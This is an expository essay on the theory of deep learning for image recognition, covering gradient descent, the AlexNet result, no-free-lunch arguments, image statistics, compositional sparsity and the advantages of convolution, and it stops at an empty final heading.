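# Why Deep Networks Learn to Recognise Images, and What Theory Does Not Yet Explain

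## Learning to recognise images by gradient descent

Image recognition is the task of naming what a photograph shows from its pixels alone. Since 2012 the leading method has been the deep neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers. A computer tunes those numbers on labelled examples until the function's outputs agree with the labels, and the tuned network then labels most new photographs correctly too. Engineers know every operation in this procedure, but nobody has an accepted theory that derives the measured accuracy from the network's design, the photographs and the tuning rule. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue that such a theory is emerging, but they grant that no unified framework yet explains why networks perform as well as they do.

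### From pixels to a label

A digital photograph is a list of numbers. In the usual encoding, each pixel of a greyscale image holds a whole number from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and each pixel of a colour image holds three such numbers, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, *Introduction to Computer Vision*, 2026). A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is therefore a list of 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function that takes such a list and returns a label or, more often, a probability for each label in a fixed set.

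A neural network builds this function out of layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies its inputs by its own weights, adds the products, and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sum, commonly max(0, x), which turns negative sums into zero. Without the nonlinear function, a stack of layers could compute only weighted sums of the original input. A layer's outputs together form its representation of the image, which is the input to the next layer. The last layer converts its sums into probabilities. The weights determine which function the network computes.

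Training means choosing the weights. It needs a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the labelled examples. For one image the standard choice is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. A network that spreads its probability evenly over 1,000 labels has a loss of about 6.9, one that gives the right label a probability of one half has a loss of 0.69, and certainty in the right label brings the loss to zero. Gradient descent then repeats one update:

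θ ← θ − η ∇L(θ)

Here θ is all the weights together, L is the average loss, ∇L is the list of slopes (how fast the loss rises as each weight increases), and η is a small step size called the learning rate. Each step moves the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, or SGD, estimates the slopes from a small batch of examples at each step, because using the whole collection each time would be far too slow.

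Backpropagation computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight in a single backward pass through the network. It starts from the loss and applies the chain rule layer by layer, reusing the results from later layers to compute those for earlier ones. Measuring the slopes one by one would require changing each of millions of weights slightly and rerunning the network after each change.

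A network could reach a low loss on the training examples by storing them, so researchers measure its accuracy on a test set of examples that they did not use to choose the weights. Generalisation means performing well on new inputs from the same source as the training data.

Two designs dominate image recognition. In a convolutional network, a layer applies the same small filters at every position of the image, so a filter that responds to a vertical edge in one corner responds to it everywhere. A vision transformer, which Dosovitskiy and colleagues introduced in 2021, cuts the image into patches and learns, through an operation called attention, which patches to combine. *ViT-5* (2026) reports 86.0% accuracy for its own transformer and 85.5% for the best earlier convolutional network, with both trained on the same 1,000-category collection. Since the two designs are almost equally accurate,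 an explanation of why networks recognise images can't rest entirely on the peculiarities of either.

### The 2012 result

In 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network built at the University of Toronto, won the ImageNet challenge. Programs in this annual contest sorted photographs from the web into 1,000 categories and were ranked by top-5 error, the share of test photographs whose correct label was missing from the program's five most probable labels. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017), a reprint of the AlexNet team's 2012 paper, reports an error of 15.3% for the winning entry and 26.2% for the runner-up, which averaged several classifiers that used hand-designed features.

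The headline gap slightly overstates the network's advantage. The 15.3% error came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first trained on a larger ImageNet collection. With only the contest's data, the Toronto team's error was 16.4%, the figure that *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) lists, and a single network's error was 18.2%, still eight points lower than the runner-up's.

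AlexNet had 60 million weights in eight layers and was trained on about 1.2 million photographs. The team started from small random weights and ran SGD in batches of 128 images for roughly 90 passes through the collection. This took some 840,000 steps, over five to six days on two graphics cards. Most of the network's information about the visual world came from this training. Its designers supplied some by hand, through the convolutional layout and through extra training images. They made these images by shifting, mirroring and recolouring the originals, on the assumption that such changes don't alter which object is shown.

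Before this, as Krizhevsky and colleagues recall, most vision researchers thought that recognition systems had to be designed by hand from a detailed understanding of the task. A leading conference had rejected a neural-network paper from Yann LeCun's group because it gave no insight into how to design a vision system. The contest settled that neural networks worked better, but the reviewers' concern about insight is still valid.

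As of 2026, the strongest classifiers rank the correct label first on about 90% of ImageNet photographs, compared with 63% for AlexNet's best ensemble. The score is nearly uninformative now. *When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues) had already noted models above 90%, and *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an error rate of about 20% in the benchmark's validation labels.

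### Why success needs an explanation

Fitting a million examples does not guarantee that a method will do well on the next one. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published versions of a theorem to this effect in the 1990s, under the names "no free lunch" and "conservation law". A toy world is enough to work through it.

There are 2⁹ = 512 possible images of 3 by 3 pixels in which each pixel is either black or white. If each image belongs to one of two classes, A or B, there are 2⁵¹² ways to label all of them, a number with 155 digits. Only one of these labellings is correct. A learner gets the correct labels of 100 images and must predict the labels of the other 412.

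The 100 examples are consistent with 2⁴¹² labellings of the images. Each of the 412 unseen images belongs to A in exactly half of these labellings and to B in the other half, because every labelling that puts it in A can be paired with one that puts it in B and is otherwise identical. Whatever the learner predicts for an unseen image is therefore right in half of the labellings. Averaged over all of them, the learner gets 206 of the unseen images right, the same average as random guessing.

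This count does not depend on how the learner works. If the 100 examples all fit the rule "A if the image contains a complete black row", one learner might extend the rule to the remaining images, and another might predict the opposite of the rule on all of them. Both would average 206. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a version small enough to check on paper, with eight kinds of oatmeal that are either tasty or not. After six bowls have been labelled, four labellings remain possible for the other two, and any prediction is entirely right in one, half right in two and entirely wrong in one.

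A given learner also scores far above the average on very few labellings. In about 95% of the surviving labellings of the 3-by-3 world, it scores between 45% and 55% on the unseen images, and it reaches 90% in fewer than one in 10⁶⁰. Networks do reach 90% on photographs, so the true labelling of photographs must be among the tiny fraction of logically possible labellings that suit these networks.

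The averaging itself is open to objection, because weighting all labellings equally assumes that the next unseen case is equally likely to have either label, however many examples have come in. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, so all learners do equally badly there. Wolpert argues that the theorem never required anyone to believe in such a world. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), he uses the uniform average as a tool to show that performance depends on how well the learner is "aligned" with the problems it actually meets. He adds that showing the real world to be non-uniform is not enough to answer the theorem, since a non-uniform world could just as well favour the perverse learner.

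Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden is on Wolpert to justify giving the uniform average any special standing, and they seem right. But they still accept a weaker claim that needs no averaging: for every rule that maps data to predictions, there is some situation in which it fails while another rule succeeds. In the 3-by-3 world, for example, every learner has a surviving labelling that contradicts its predictions on all 412 unseen images. The weaker claim is enough for explaining vision networks. A learner that succeeds must have an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some of the functions that fit the data over others, and that bias must match the images.

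One proposal is that the match consists of simplicity. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure the complexity of a labelling by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Almost no labellings can be compressed much, since at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of them have a program k or more bits shorter than the plain list of labels. The black-row rule takes one line of code, which makes it very unusual among the 2⁵¹² labellings. Goldblum and colleagues then used trained convolutional networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, to well below the length that random labels would need. They also reshaped tables of data on subjects such as airline delays into images and trained convolutional networks on them. The networks still generalised, although such tables have no spatial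 layout.

On this evidence, some of the match has nothing to do with vision. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) makes the corresponding point in a toy setting with seven yes-or-no inputs. A preference for simple functions gives no advantage there when averaged over all targets, but it can help a great deal when the target is less than maximally complex.

However, the compression result only partly explains the network's success. If a network of modest description length predicts the labels well, the labels are necessarily compressible, so the finding partly restates that success. Simple rules can also be useless on photographs. "A if the number of black pixels is even" is as short a program as the black-row rule, but a learner that favoured it would fail on photographs. A satisfying explanation has to identify the regularities in photographs, such as objects being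 made of parts and parts of edges, and show that the network and its training favour them.

### Five questions in one

"Why does it work?" combines several questions that have separate answers, and interest has shifted among them over the decades. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists first asked which functions a model can represent, then when learning from limited data generalises, and later found that their tidy answers did not hold for deep networks, whose internal representations also needed explaining.

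In the 3-by-3 world, a network can trivially represent the right function. One unit can respond to exactly one of the 512 images, so 512 units can reproduce any labelling. There are far too many possible photographs to give each its own unit, so the question for photographs is whether a network of feasible size can represent the right function. The 3-by-3 case also shows that being able to represent the right function guarantees little, because a network that can represent every labelling can also represent all the wrong ones.

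Gradient descent starts from random weights and repeatedly adjusts them to reduce the error, but the right weights might exist without any such downhill path leading to them. Early experience supported this worry. According to Krizhevsky and colleagues, many researchers who struggled with many-layered networks in the 1980s concluded that learning from random weights was too hard. Looking back twenty years later, Krizhevsky and colleagues attributed the difficulty to a lack of data and computing power.

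AlexNet shows why it is puzzling that a function fitted to training images also works on new ones. Picking one label out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the labels on 1.2 million examples provide about 12 million bits to determine 60 million weights. The network was overparameterised, meaning that it had more weights than it needed to fit the training data. It did overfit badly until Krizhevsky and colleagues added the altered images and dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in certain layers at each training step. Later experiments, in which similar networks fitted even random labels, showed that a good fit to the training data cannot explain generalisation on its own.

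A feature is a property of the input that a unit, or a direction in a layer's activity, responds to. AlexNet's first layer learned filters for edges and colour blobs. In its last hidden layer, photographs of elephants in very different poses lay close together although their pixels had little in common. Such features can carry over to other image collections. *Xray-Visual Models* (2026) reports 89.3% accuracy on ImageNet from a network trained on other images, with only a linear classifier fitted to its frozen representation. But high accuracy doesn't show which features a network uses. A network that recognises cows by the grass under them will score well as long as the test cows stand on grass. A cue like this, which is predictive in the training data but not in general, is called a shortcut.

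Finally, an ordinary test set cannot show whether performance survives changed conditions, because it comes from the same source as the training data and shares that source's quirks, including labelling mistakes. Kisel and colleagues relabelled the validation photographs for 625 of the ImageNet categories. Among photographs with a single correct label, EVA-02, the strongest ImageNet-trained network in their comparison, matched the new annotators' label on 96% of those where they had kept the original label, but on only 27% of those where they had changed it. Some of that drop must reflect harder pictures. But GPT-4o, a general-purpose model that did worse than EVA-02 overall, did better on the photographs with changed labels, matching 38%, which suggests that EVA-02 had partly learned the original labellers' habits along with the objects.

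Robustness means keeping performance when conditions change. The images may come from a different source than the training data, which is called distribution shift, or someone may perturb an individual image. In the extreme case, the perturbation is so slight that a person notices no relevant difference, yet the network's answer changes. As Goldblum and colleagues note, the no-free-lunch argument has no bearing on either kind of change. It concerns whole labelling problems on which a learner does badly, whereas a network can do well on its own problem, including the test set, and still fail on a photograph from a different camera.

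## Regularities in images and why depth can exploit them

If a learner can succeed only when its bias matches its problem, an explanation of image recognition has to begin with how photographs differ from arbitrary grids of numbers. Several of these differences are easy to measure, but it is harder to tell which are necessary for a deep network to succeed.

### Correlated pixels

Neighbouring pixels tend to have similar values because most of them show the same surface under the same light, and the similarity fades gradually with distance. The power spectrum is another way to describe this regularity. Any image is a sum of waves of light and dark, from slow gradients across the whole frame to ripples two pixels wide, and the spectrum measures how strongly each spatial frequency f (the number of cycles across the image) contributes. In photographs, power falls roughly as 1/f², whereas in random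 noise it is the same at all frequencies.

A two-dimensional image has waves in every direction, so the number of distinct waves with frequency near f grows in proportion to f. Because the power per wave is proportional to f⁻², the total power between f and 2f is proportional to the integral of f⁻² × f, which is ln 2 for any f. Each doubling of frequency therefore adds the same amount of variation, so enlarging or shrinking a photograph barely changes its statistics. In *Why and When Can Deep*, Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016) follow Daniel Ruderman's analysis and attribute this to the way objects are made of parts, which are themselves smaller clusters of similar surfaces.

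The spectrum contains exactly the same information as the correlations between pairs of pixels, but it doesn't record how the waves line up. Shifting the waves in a photograph at random while keeping the strength of each one leaves the spectrum unchanged, but turns the picture into something like cloud. Edges and objects disappear because an edge requires many waves to line up in one place. Olshausen and Field (1996) argue in *Natural image statistics and efficient coding* that much of the important structure in images is of this kind and takes more than pairwise statistics to describe.

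### Edges from a sparse code

In the same year, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, showed that a simple learning rule can find some of this structure without any labels. A sparse code describes each small patch of an image with a few active elements out of a large set. In its standard form, the method approximates a patch I by a weighted sum of patterns φᵢ with coefficients aᵢ, and looks for the patterns that minimise

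‖I − Σ aᵢφᵢ‖² + λ Σ S(aᵢ)

over many patches. The first term penalises errors in reconstructing the patch. The second penalises using many coefficients at once (S could be the absolute value, for instance), and λ sets the balance between them. The algorithm alternates between finding the best coefficients for the current patterns and nudging the patterns to reduce the total.

When Olshausen and Field trained a sparse coding model on unlabelled natural images, the patterns it learned were localised, oriented and selective for one scale, so each resembled a short piece of edge at a particular place and angle. A model can evidently learn edge filters without labels. Cells in the mammalian visual cortex respond most strongly to similar patterns, and so do the filters in AlexNet's first layer.

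The edges came from natural images combined with a sparsity requirement that Olshausen and Field had chosen. They also computed the principal components of 8-by-8 patches from natural scenes. These components capture the most variance using only pairwise correlations, but they were not localised and did not resemble the cortical cells. A list of the edges in a photograph is also not enough to label it, since it leaves open which arrangements of edges make a dog.

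### How many ways photographs vary

Another way to measure structure is to count the independent ways in which images can vary. Photographs of a single rigid object might differ in camera position, lighting and little else, however many pixels they have. The number of variables needed to describe a collection of images is its intrinsic dimension.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, estimated it from the distances between images. In a space of D dimensions, the number of points within distance r of a given point grows as r^D. On a line, one has to go twice as far to find twice as many neighbours, but in 26 dimensions it is enough to go 2.7% further. If Tⱼ is the distance from an image to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

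D = [ (1/(k−1)) Σ ln(Tₖ/Tⱼ) ]⁻¹

with the sum running over j from 1 to k − 1. Nearly equal distances give small logarithms and hence a high dimension. Pope and colleagues averaged the bracketed quantity over many images before inverting it. Depending on k, they got 7 to 13 for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images contain 150,528 numbers each.

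These estimates are probably too low. Pope and colleagues tested the method on pictures from a generative network, which turns a list of 128 random numbers into a realistic image. When they let only 10 of the numbers vary, the estimates for pictures of basenji dogs were near 10. When they let 64 or all 128 vary, the estimates levelled off at about 20 to 32. They also added noise with 512 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, which guarantees a true dimension of at least 512, but the estimates were only 31 to 43, almost the range they reported for ImageNet. They had expected some underestimation, because the noise was a small part of the variation and the samples were few. Other estimation methods give values for CIFAR-10 anywhere from 7 to 96. Photographs surely have far fewer degrees of freedom than pixels, but the estimate of a few dozen is not reliable.

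The experiments on learning are more convincing than the absolute estimates of intrinsic dimension. Pope and colleagues generated pictures of basenjis and beagles, varied the number of free inputs to the generator, and trained the same convolutional network to tell the breeds apart. With more free inputs, the network needed more examples to reach a given error. Changing the width of the pictures from 16 to 256 pixels, with the free inputs held at 128, made little difference. Collections of real photographs with higher intrinsic dimension also mostly needed more examples, but some of the learning curves crossed, so intrinsic dimension isn't the only thing that determines how hard a collection is to learn.

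### The curse of dimensionality

The amount of data needed to learn a function can grow exponentially with the number of input dimensions, a problem called the curse of dimensionality. Recording a function at every combination of ten values per input takes 100 measurements for two inputs and 100 million for eight.

Favero's doctoral thesis, *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025), expresses the curse of dimensionality as a rate. If a learner knows only that the target function doesn't change abruptly, its error falls with the number of examples P about as slowly as P^(−1/D), so halving the error takes 2^D times as much data. This is hopeless for D = 150,528, and even for D = 26, the bottom of the range for ImageNet, halving the error takes about 67 million times as much data.

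Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps enormously, but it isn't enough. Favero also points out that kernel methods, which predict from a fixed measure of similarity to the training examples, can take advantage of low dimension and smoothness too, yet they often do much worse than deep networks. The advantage of deep networks should then come from something kernel methods can't use.

The curse also applies to the size of the network. Consider a function of d inputs with m continuous derivatives of bounded size, and a shallow network, meaning one with a single hidden layer. Polynomials of degree q can approximate such a function with an error of about q⁻ᵐ, and a shallow network needs on the order of q^d units to reproduce them. To bring the error down to e, q has to be about e^(−1/m), so the network needs on the order of

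e^(−d/m)

units. Poggio and colleagues cite results showing that no reasonable method can do better if smoothness is all one knows about the function. Smoothness would cancel the curse only if m grew along with d, and nobody has a reason to expect a function of photographs to have 150,000 well-behaved derivatives.

### Functions built from small functions

Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio (2016), in *Learning Functions*, proposed a different kind of structure. A compositional function is one built from simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few inputs. With eight inputs and two-input parts, it might look like this:

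f = h₇( h₅(h₁(x₁,x₂), h₂(x₃,x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅,x₆), h₄(x₇,x₈)) )

The parts form a binary tree with four functions at the bottom, two in the middle and one at the top. A deep network with the same layout can devote a small group of units to each part. Since each part has only two inputs, the formula for shallow networks gives e^(−2/m) units per group, and a tree with d inputs has d − 1 parts. The whole network needs about

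(d − 1) e^(−2/m)

units. The number of inputs has moved out of the exponent and become a multiplier.

Ignoring constants, for d = 8, m = 2 and e = 0.1, the shallow formula gives 0.1⁻⁴ = 10,000 units and the deep one gives 7 × 0.1⁻¹ = 70. At the size of an ImageNet picture, d = 150,528, with m and e unchanged, the shallow formula gives 10 to the power 75,264 units and the deep one gives about 1.5 million.

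The constants matter at this scale because small errors at the bottom of the tree pass through every level above. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025), a note that lists GPT-5 as co-author, bounds the total error by L·K^(L−1)·e, where L is the number of levels, K is the most that any level can magnify a difference in its inputs, and e is the error in each part. A binary tree over an ImageNet picture has 18 levels. If K is 1, as the 2016 theorem's limits on the derivatives ensure, each part has to be 18 times more accurate, which raises the count to about 27 million units. If every level could double a difference, the same bound would call for about 3.6 trillion. That is still far below the shallow count, but the guarantee is useful only when the parts don't magnify differences much.

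Poggio and colleagues point out that the network's wiring only has to contain the function's tree, not match it exactly. This matters in practice because nobody knows the tree for the function that recognises dogs.

### What depth adds

The comparison of 10,000 with 70 is imperfect because the shallow figure is what the hardest smooth function requires, whereas the deep figure applies only to compositional functions. Some compositional functions are just as easy for a shallow network. For example, the sum of all the pixels is a tree of two-input additions, but a single unit can compute it. Showing that depth is necessary requires identifying specific functions that small shallow networks can't approximate.

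Some functions need far fewer units in a deep network than in a shallow one. Matus Telgarsky's examples work by repeatedly folding an interval. The "tent" function rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as its input goes from 0 to 1, and two units that compute max(0, x) can produce it. Feeding its output into a second copy gives two tents, and a third copy gives four. After 20 layers, a network with 40 such units produces a function with more than a million straight pieces. A shallow network with one input gains at most one piece per unit, so it needs about a million units to compute the same function. Ronen Eldan and Ohad Shamir found functions of the distance from a centre point that a network with two hidden layers can represent with a modest number of units, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many as the number of inputs grows.

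However, these are existence proofs, and a line with half a million teeth is not much like a rule for recognising dogs. Another standard example is weaker than its reputation. Poggio and colleagues include parity (whether an odd or even number of inputs are on) among the functions for which depth saves exponentially many units, and they connect this with Johan Håstad's theorem about shallow circuits. Håstad's theorem concerns logic gates. In an ordinary network, one hidden layer can add up the inputs to get a total s and compute

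max(0, s) − 2 max(0, s−1) + 2 max(0, s−2) − …

which is 1 when s is odd and 0 when it is even. That takes one unit per input, or nine for the 3-by-3 images of the toy world.

The case for depth in vision therefore depends on whether recognising objects is a compositional task with parts that need the depth. Poggio and colleagues warn that this is a property of the function being computed, so it doesn't follow from photographs being made of parts. Some questions about a picture of a face have no useful decomposition, and one can multiply together a list of random numbers in a tree. They consider the argument that questions about the physical world must be local at every scale because physics is, and find it unsatisfactory. They guess that the brain's wiring limits people to questions with local, layered answers, but don't claim to have shown this.

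There is some indirect evidence that the images themselves are hierarchical. Favero modelled data as the output of a simple grammar that builds large features from smaller ones, and predicted an abrupt transition in how image-generating networks assemble a picture. Experiments on images and text found this transition. This supports the parts-of-parts description of the data but, as warned above, doesn't establish what the labelling function looks like.

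### Is every useful function compositional?

A more ambitious answer is that the labelling function has to be compositional because every efficiently computable function is. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Position* for a property they call compositional sparsity. A function of d inputs is compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many functions (in d), each depending on no more than a small constant number of variables. A function is efficiently computable if a computer can evaluate it in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input. They argue that compositional sparsity drives the success of deep networks and that a theory of deep learning must include it.

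The proof starts by unrolling a computation of T steps into a circuit of about T log T logic gates. Any gate with many inputs can be split into a tree of two-input gates. For example, an AND of 12 inputs becomes 11 two-input ANDs. The resulting network of small functions has a size polynomial in d. Combining this with the approximation bounds, Danhofer and colleagues conclude that a deep network of polynomial size can approximate any efficiently computable function.

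Logic gates work on bits, while the bounds above concern smooth functions of real numbers, so combining them takes some care. Poggio does this by fixing the precision of inputs and outputs and replacing each gate with a small group of units that imitates it. With these changes, the result about representation seems right.

The result that every efficiently computable function has a sparse decomposition explains less than it appears to. A trained network that labels photographs well is itself an efficiently computable function, so the existence of a sparse decomposition follows from the success it was supposed to explain. The compressibility of image labels had the same weakness as evidence for a simplicity bias. The 2016 claim was more informative and could more easily have been proved wrong, because Mhaskar, Liao and Poggio expected deep networks to have no advantage on "the many functions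 that are not compositional". Once the class includes everything a computer can evaluate in reasonable time, membership no longer distinguishes the problems on which networks succeed from those on which they fail.

Parity is a good example. The parity of d pixels can be computed by a tree of d − 1 two-input functions, so it is as compositionally sparse as any function of d pixels could be. Suppose a network must learn by gradient descent to label random black-and-white images by the parity of a secret subset of their pixels. There are 2^d possible subsets, and the labellings they define are all uncorrelated with one another. With a squared-error loss, the labels affect the slope of the loss for each weight only through their correlation with one function of the image, the rate at which the network's output changes with that weight. That function's squared correlations with all 2^d labellings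 add up to at most 1, so they average at most 2^(−d). For 30 pixels that is about one in a billion, and a batch would need roughly a billion images before the signal stood out from the sampling noise.

Each example gives one equation about which pixels belong to the subset, and a little over 30 examples are usually enough to solve for it by elimination. A small network can also represent the answer. Gradient descent fails because knowing all but one of the relevant pixels is no better than knowing none, so the error doesn't fall as the network gets closer to the answer.

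Danhofer and colleagues concede that compositional sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. They cite a 1986 result by Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, which shows that no efficient algorithm can learn all small circuits from examples if one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and most cryptography assumes they exist. The concession is hard to reconcile with the paper's opening claim that compositional sparsity explains how networks "represent, learn and generalize". Poggio asserts that sparsity also makes optimisation efficient, by narrowing the search, but offers no proof. If this means that every such function can be learned efficiently from examples, it would contradict the 1986 result.

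Image recognition may differ from parity in that learning some of the relevant features already improves predictions. Danhofer and colleagues describe "staircase" functions, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ with inputs of ±1. The last term alone is a parity, but here x₁ correlates with the output, and a learner that has found x₁ needs only one more variable to find x₁x₂. Earlier work showed that a form of stochastic gradient descent, applied layer by layer to specialised networks, can learn functions of this type. Recognition plausibly has such steps, since a patch of fur is some evidence of a dog even before the learner knows anything about snouts. The theorem about efficient computation does not establish that parts and labels in photographs are correlated in this way.

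Danhofer and colleagues derive that any efficiently computable function is learnable if the learner gets separate training examples for each of its parts. ImageNet labels don't provide such examples. A label such as "basenji" applies to the whole picture and gives no information about where the ears are. The paper leaves open whether gradient descent can discover the parts from such labels or needs help from the architecture. It also leaves open which parts gradient descent would find, because the same function can have many sparse decompositions. The training photographs don't determine the function itself either, so a network may learn to label cows by the grass under them, which is also a compositionally sparse function.

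## What convolution and attention build in before training

Image labels don't mark the parts of objects, so a network may need some help finding those parts from its wiring, which its designers fix before training. Convolutional networks have strong assumptions about images built into their wiring, and vision transformers have weaker ones. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives input from every unit in the layer below, has almost none, so it is the natural baseline for measuring how much the assumptions help.

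### Locality, weight sharing and pooling

A convolutional layer is local, meaning that each unit receives input from only a small window of the image, often 3 by 3 pixels. The layer also uses the same filters at every position, which is called weight sharing.

Suppose a layer applies 64 filters at every pixel of a 224-by-224 colour image, giving about 3.2 million units. If every unit were connected to all 150,528 input numbers, the layer would need 483 billion weights. Locality limits each unit to a 3-by-3 window in three colours, which contains 27 numbers, and so reduces the count to 87 million. With weight sharing, each filter uses the same 27 weights at every pixel, so the 64 filters need only 1,728 in all.

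Stacking layers lets a network with small filters respond to larger patterns. A unit in the second layer takes input from 3 by 3 positions in the first, whose windows together cover 5 by 5 pixels. After eight such layers, the region of the image that can affect a unit, called its receptive field, measures 17 by 17 pixels.

Weight sharing makes a filter's responses move with an object. Take a row of eight pixels, 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0, and a filter that subtracts each pixel from the one to its right. The responses are 0 1 0 −1 0 0 0, with the 1 marking the left edge of the bright bar. If the bar moves three pixels to the right, the responses become 0 0 0 0 1 0 −1, which is the same pattern moved by three. A response f is called equivariant if it moves with the object, so that f(Ux) = U f(x), where U is the shift, and invariant if it stays the same, so that f(Ux) = f(x). The largest response in the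 row is invariant, since it equals 1 wherever the bar is.

Naming an object ultimately requires invariance, and pooling supplies some of it by replacing a group of responses with their maximum or average. Pooling over the whole image removes all information about position, while pooling over small blocks removes only some. In the original row, for example, the maxima over blocks of two responses are 1 0 0 0. Moving the bar one pixel to the left leaves them unchanged, but moving it one pixel to the right gives 0 1 0 0. Most networks surround the image with zeros so that the filters fit at the borders, and as a result the responses near a border carry some information about position.

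A vision transformer typically cuts the same image into 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels and applies the same weights to each. In an attention layer, every patch i produces three short lists of n numbers, a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. Its output is

Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ, with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ·kⱼ/√n),

where the sum runs over all patches and the aᵢⱼ add up to 1. The strength of each connection thus depends on the image, and a patch in one corner can draw on the opposite corner in the very first layer. Rearranging the patches would merely rearrange the outputs, so designers add a code for its position to each patch. The transformer keeps weight sharing and the coarse locality of the patches, but training usually has to discover which patches belong together.

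### What the constraints save

A wide enough fully connected network can compute the same function as any given convolutional network if most of its weights are zero and others are equal. Convolution's advantage must therefore come from which function training finds. Li, Zhang and Arora (2020) proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* that this advantage can be very large.

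Their proof uses a symmetry of training. Suppose someone applies a fixed rotation R to every image, treated as a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value. Each new pixel is then a mixture of all the old ones, and a person could not recognise the image. A first-layer unit computes w·x, and (Rw)·(Rx) = w·x, so a network with rotated first-layer weights gives the same outputs on the rotated images as the original network gives on the originals. Gaussian random starting weights are as likely to be Rw as w, and each step of SGD adds a combination of training images to w, so the symmetry holds throughout training. A fully connected network therefore learns the rotated images exactly as well, on average, as the original ones.

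A toy task shows how the rotation symmetry limits the network. Each image has d pixels, all zero except one, which is +1 or −1, and the label is that pixel's sign. After fewer than d/2 training examples, at least half of new images have their non-zero pixel in a position not seen in training. Such an image has an inner product of zero with every training image. Because of the rotation symmetry, the network's prediction depends only on those inner products, so it can't depend on the sign. The network is therefore wrong on half of these images, which is at least a quarter of all new images. A convolutional network that applies one shared weight to every pixel and adds up the results could learn the task from a single example.

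For their main theorem, Li and colleagues used inputs of random noise, each d numbers long, labelled by whether the first half has a larger sum of squares than the second. A fully connected network of any depth and width, trained with SGD from Gaussian weights, needs on the order of d² examples. In effect, it has to distinguish the right task from all its rotated versions, and specifying a rotation in d dimensions takes about d²/2 numbers. A small convolutional network needs a number of examples that doesn't grow with d, but it suits this task unusually well, because if it squares its filter outputs and pools each half separately, it only has to learn to compare two numbers.

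The optimiser Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, which breaks the rotation symmetry. A weaker symmetry remains, since a fully connected network still learns equally well after a fixed shuffling of the pixels. Li and colleagues prove a smaller gap for this case. Their task is to distinguish two neighbouring white pixels from two white pixels with a black one between them, on a strip of d pixels. A fully connected network needs at least d/10 examples to reach an expected error of 25%, whereas a convolutional network that fits nine examples has a 99% chance of making no errors.

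They also compared trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, labelled by whether the first colour channel was stronger than the second. The convolutional networks consistently did better than fully connected ones trained on the same number of examples. In the three-layer versions, the first layer had 270 weights in the convolutional network and 30.7 million in the fully connected one. The experiment shows that convolution can reduce the number of examples needed on real images, but it doesn't measure the reduction for object recognition, because the label had nothing to do with objects.

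Locality probably matters more than weight sharing. In a paper with Francesco Cagnetta and Matthieu Wyart, Favero found that locality controls how fast the error falls as examples accumulate. Weight sharing doesn't change that rate, and in their analysis it only reduces the number of examples needed by a constant factor. Favero later analysed convolutional networks in the limit of infinite width, where the mathematics is simpler, and found that they overcome the curse of dimensionality when the target function is local.

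### Learning the constraints from images

If convolution mainly reduces the number of training examples a network needs, a network without it should be able to do as well given enough data or a suitable training method. In *Towards Learning Convolutions from Scratch* (2020), Behnam Neyshabur trained fully connected networks with a method that pushes weights towards zero and deletes the small ones. The surviving connections were mostly local, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to about 85%, then a record for fully connected networks. The method treats all pixels alike and would have done equally well if the pixels had been shuffled the same way in every image, so the locality must have come from the training images.

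Alessandro Ingrosso and Sebastian Goldt (2022) trained fully connected networks on artificial images whose statistics they could control. The networks developed local filters that tiled the image, much like those of a convolutional network trained on the same task, but only when the images had structure beyond pairwise correlations, such as sharp edges. Local filters did not appear when the images had the same pairwise correlations without that structure. The principal components of natural images, which depend only on pairwise correlations, are not local either.

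Fully connected networks also improve with scale. Gregor Bachmann, Sotiris Anagnostidis and Thomas Hofmann (2023) trained them on a large labelled image collection and then adapted them to smaller ones. The networks reached about 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but remained far behind convolutional networks on ImageNet. Data can replace much of what convolution builds in, but it takes a lot of data to do so.

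Transformers went through a milder version of this. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that their transformers did worse than comparable convolutional networks when trained on ImageNet alone, but overtook them after training on some 300 million images. The near-tie in *ViT-5* between networks trained only on ImageNet shows that better training methods have since removed this handicap. Samuel Smith and colleagues (2023) trained convolutional networks on about four billion images and matched the reported accuracy of transformers that had used similar amounts of computing.

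Comparing the two designs tests only whether the later layers need to be local, because both share weights across positions and start from local pieces of the image. These ties therefore don't show that built-in structure no longer matters. Fully connected networks, which lack both of these shared features, still perform worse.

### Predicting images from two assumptions

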